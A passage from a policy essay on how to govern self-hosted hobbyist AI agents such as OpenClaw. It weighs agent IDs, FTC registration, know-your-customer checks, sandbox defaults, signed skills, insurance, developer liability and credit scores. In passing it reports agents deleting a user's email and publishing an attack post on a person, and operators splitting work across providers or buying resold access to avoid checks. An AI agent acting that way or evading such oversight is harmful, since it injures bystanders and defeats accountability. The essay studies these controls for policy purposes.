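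To separate these readings, researchers would need to compare permissions within the same companies before and after a well-known accident. If hobbyists serve as a test bed, companies should tighten the specific permission that failed, such as deleting email after Summer Yue's loss, and leave unrelated ones alone. If hobbyists mainly reveal demand, companies should loosen permissions first for the tasks that hobbyists' agents do well. Repeating the 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues would be less informative. Even if it found agents running for longer without a human, better models would justify longer runs even without OpenClaw.

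Employers could run a second test by offering staff an approved agent with firm limits. If most employees then delete their own agents, they wanted help with their work more than autonomy. If they keep their own, they were probably trying to avoid the limits.

Meta may already have some of the best evidence, because Muse has to ask users before it takes sensitive actions. Meta could measure how often users refuse, and how often they approve too quickly to have read the request. Frequent refusals would show that the prompts catch actions people don't want. If users approved almost automatically, Meta would have a commercial reason to remove the prompts, whether or not the agent had become safer.

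## What could do the work of the missing buyer, auditor and insurer?

Meta can make Muse ask before it sends an email because every Muse agent runs on Meta's computers. Nobody has that power over a self-hosted agent, so any limit has to come from the websites where it acts, the companies that sell the models and servers it uses, the framework's developers, or the law. Reid and colleagues similarly expect controls on agents across the open internet to depend more on shared rules and public infrastructure than on whoever runs the agent.

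It would be especially hard to reach an anonymous operator who spreads an agent's work over several model providers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, or someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

### Agent identifiers and registration

An agent identifier is a label that an agent presents to the services it uses, so that others can later trace an action to the agent and perhaps to a person. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) was an early proposal, and *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the details. The ID it proposes combines a unique code for one running copy of an AI system with information about it, such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created it.

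In one of their examples, a user's agent creates helper agents at several AI companies and has them make scam calls. Each helper gives the telephone company its ID, which includes a link to the agent that created it, and the company stores the ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and its user.

The links may not exist, however. The paper acknowledges that an AI company can't detect when a user's own software combines the outputs of two hosted models, which OpenClaw can do. An operator could also run an agent with no ID. The telephone company could then refuse to connect the call, which would work just as well against a downloaded model. The paper doesn't settle how people who run their own agents would get IDs, but it suggests something like Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues free security certificates to websites.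 That would identify the agent, but someone would still have to verify who operates it.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this link between agent and person to a licence plate. A trusted intermediary could hold the operator's name and release it for legal action, so the public wouldn't have to see it. The comparison fails because police can see that a car has no plate, while a website often can't tell an agent without an ID from a person using a browser. Agents, unlike cars, can also be copied in seconds. AI Frontiers, describing a workshop on agent IDs, notes that an ID scheme would have to keep track of copied and merged agents.

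Better tracing would strengthen liability. In the earlier example, a victim had to get through five steps, each with a 70% chance of success, and got through all of them 17% of the time. If an ID showed both that an agent was responsible and who ran it, two steps would become certain and the victim's chance would rise to 0.7³, or 34%. That is just above the 30% at which the hobbyist with $50,000 would pay for the precaution under a negligence rule.

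The existing identity schemes are voluntary. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation took on the Agent Name Service, which ties an agent's identity to an internet domain name. Eleven organisations support it. *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting* (Sine, 2026) argues for the service. Sine is an executive of GoDaddy, which contributed to the project and sells domain names. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points to competing schemes and to the domain industry's commercial interest in the service. A domain name wouldn't necessarily identify a hobbyist, because registrars often keep owners' names out of public records. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype ID for AI systems that write research papers, with a record that names the human operator. Journals could ask for this ID at submission, and open-source projects could ask for it when code is contributed.

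Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 and sent to a Senate committee, would make registration compulsory for some uses. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) describes a draft under which only agents registered with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act for people on large online platforms. Agents would have to keep real-time records, and the FTC could remove providers that broke the rules. These requirements would do part of an auditor's job, but mainly for the agent's own user. They would do little for a stranger who lost a gym reservation, because the agent's duties of care and loyalty are to its user.

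The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the bill assumes people get their agents from a provider. The bill doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, or settle who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions. A hobbyist might have to register as the provider of a single agent and wait up to 180 days for the FTC to evaluate it, or might avoid both by having the agent use a browser.

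### Identity checks by model and server companies

Banks have to verify their customers' identities under know-your-customer rules, and companies that sell models or rent out servers could do the same. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government ID before they could use certain models.

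If an operator used several providers, each provider would have the operator's verified name, and police with a warrant could piece the work together. An injured person still wouldn't know which companies to ask. Even if the checks made finding the operator certain, the victim's chance in the earlier example would rise only to 0.7⁴, or 24%, because the victim would still have to realise that an agent was involved. Providers could share lists of banned customers, but then one mistaken ban could cut somebody off from every major model.

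Someone who runs a downloaded model at home never encounters these checks. Criminals can also get around them by buying resold access, as some of this autumn's attackers did. But careless operators have little reason to do that, so the checks could still deter some of them. Harmless users would give up some privacy, and people without the right documents could lose access.

### Safer defaults and checked skills

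A framework's developers can limit agents without identifying anybody. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, Li, Li and Li (2026) call agents of this type "insecure by default" and propose that developers build in clear limits on what the agents may do and records that people can audit. They did not test the proposal. Some frameworks already do part of this. For example, NanoClaw isolates its agents, and Hermes Agent always blocks certain commands.

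Suppose a sandbox that is on by default would prevent half of all accidents if every operator used it, and 60% of operators leave it on. If all operators are equally accident-prone, accidents fall by 30%. They fall by less if the operators who switch it off also take the most risks. Harmless users lose some convenience, but they can change the setting.

Somebody who has never heard of a sandbox is unlikely to go looking for a framework without one, even if a strict framework loses other users to looser ones among the 31 projects the paper lists. Defaults protect this person equally well with a hosted or a downloaded model, but they won't stop an operator who means harm.

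Signing skills, and scanning them as OpenClaw already does, could make them safer in the same way. If publishers signed their skills, a marketplace that found one malicious skill could withdraw everything else from the same publisher. Li and colleagues warn that attackers can also use updates, so a marketplace would have to scan every new version. Scanners miss some malicious skills, but they can block copies of known ones. Hobbyists who share their skills would have to manage a signature and perhaps wait for approval. Neither measure would restrain an operator who writes a harmful skill for their own agent.

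### Compulsory insurance

A law could require every operator to buy insurance, so that victims would be paid even if the operator had no savings. None of the bills discussed here would require it, and Chan and colleagues mention insurance mainly as a way to build trust in agents. The operator would have to hold the policy because, as Manita and Amari put it, agents have "no insurable liability" of their own.

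For a harmless user, most of the premium could go to administration. An agent with a one in 10,000 chance of doing $20,000 of damage in a year has an expected annual loss of $2. If selling and managing the policy costs $50 a year, administration makes up 96% of the $52 premium.

To offer a discount for using a sandbox, the insurer would also have to see each agent's settings. A framework could report them automatically, but an operator can edit open-source code to send a false report.

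An anonymous operator could decline to buy insurance, whichever model the agent used. Payment companies and large websites could require proof of insurance before dealing with an agent, but they would first need an ID that links the policy to the right agent.

### Liability for developers

Courts could instead make a company further up the supply chain pay. A large model provider can afford a $1 million judgment, so it has a reason to prevent the whole loss, while a hobbyist with $50,000 can lose only that much.

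Several American bills address liability for AI systems. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would help outsiders harmed by an AI system sue its developer (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy covers operators as well as the developers Stanciuc described as its target, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Under the terms given in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable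 precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack. This would give hobbyists a new reason to be careful, but it might not cover a man who only asked whether his agent could move him up a waiting list.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's position as at odds with much of his party and the White House. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that his earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy.

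I find a narrower objection more persuasive: if an operator splits the work, a provider may have to pay for harm it couldn't foresee. The provider could protect itself by refusing more requests, but that might push harmless customers toward downloaded models that no provider monitors. Hawley and Murphy's standard of reasonable precautions partly answers this objection, since a provider wouldn't have to pay merely because its model was involved.

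With a downloaded model, liability can influence only what the developer does before release. Liability might have led other companies to remove hacking material from their training data, as Moonshot did. Many of the best open-weight models come from China, so the AI LEAD Act would also require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* explains that a developer who didn't comply could not deploy AI systems in the country. Naming an agent would make the developer easier to sue, but it wouldn't remove the copies people already had.

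### A credit record for agents

Writing in Fortune in November 2026, Lopez called for an AI credit system because liability and domain names help only when an agent has an owner. RNWY, a project connected to Lopez's AI Rights Institute, shows how one could work. Each agent has a permanent identity tied to a cryptocurrency wallet, and builds a history and a score that others can check before dealing with it. The AI Rights Institute's *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe* argues that even a purely self-interested system will tend to cooperate if its record affects what it can achieve later.

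Companies are building something similar for online shopping, though for agents with known owners. theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau* reports that Experian launched a scheme in April that links a verified consumer to an agent and continuously scores the agent's behaviour. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, enforces the scheme.

Anyone with a bad record can open a new wallet. RNWY's answer is that a new identity has no history, and a history can't be built quickly. That works only if others refuse to deal with newcomers, which would also shut out honest beginners. A patient operator could also build up histories for several wallets in advance. Even a good record is weak evidence of how an agent will behave if its operator has recently switched it to a different model.

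A score matters most when an agent needs somebody's cooperation, for example to buy something. The agent that attacked Shambaugh didn't need his cooperation, because it published the post on its own website.

### The two hard cases

Someone who runs an agent on a downloaded model avoids the checks that depend on a model provider, but a website can still demand an ID whichever model the agent uses.

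| Proposal | Anonymous operator, several providers | Operator with a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| IDs and registration | Work where a service demands an ID tied to a verified person | The same, if somebody outside issues the ID |
| Identity checks | Help police, but each provider sees only part of the work | No effect at home; possible on a rented server |
| Safe defaults | Prevent accidents unless the operator turns them off | The same |
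| Signed and scanned skills | Protect against other people's bad skills | The same |
| Compulsory insurance | Easy to ignore unless services demand proof | The same |
| Developer liability | Gives each provider a reason to act on what it can see | Affects only decisions before release |
| Credit record | Weak, because the operator can start again | The same |

### The case for leaving hobbyists alone

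Most operators probably harm nobody, but all of these measures would burden them. Suppose a rule costs each operator $50 a year in time and fees, and one operator in 1,000 does $10,000 of harm a year. The average harm is $10 per operator, so the rule costs five times as much as all the harm it could prevent.

Rare disasters could change that result. In the earlier example, a shared skill failed on 300,000 machines and did $90 million of damage in a day. One such day every ten years would add $30 per operator per year and bring the total to $40, still less than the cost of the rule. One every five years would bring it to $70. The case for a general rule may therefore depend on how often large shared failures will happen, which nobody knows.

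Open tools also have benefits that a fee or a registration form could put at risk. People can learn how agents work by taking one apart. Researchers found hundreds of flaws in OpenClaw partly because they could read its code, while outsiders can't read Muse's. According to 葉's report, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, saying these models improve defence and transparency. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks they are more likely to do the opposite. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips that run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

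Rules can also make people more dependent on a few companies. Senator Mark Warner's office presents the *AI AGENT Act* (2026) as a way to avoid a market dominated by a few major players. Yet Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that if services require IDs that are hard to get, people who run their own agents may have to switch to a company's agent. Ball, in a draft federal statute, similarly says that differing state rules for AI developers are especially hard on startups and open-source communities.

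Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper suggests a compromise in which services ask for IDs mainly when an agent makes large payments or contacts people. They would still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a limit on the number of requests. A hobbyist's agent that only tidied files at home would never need an ID.
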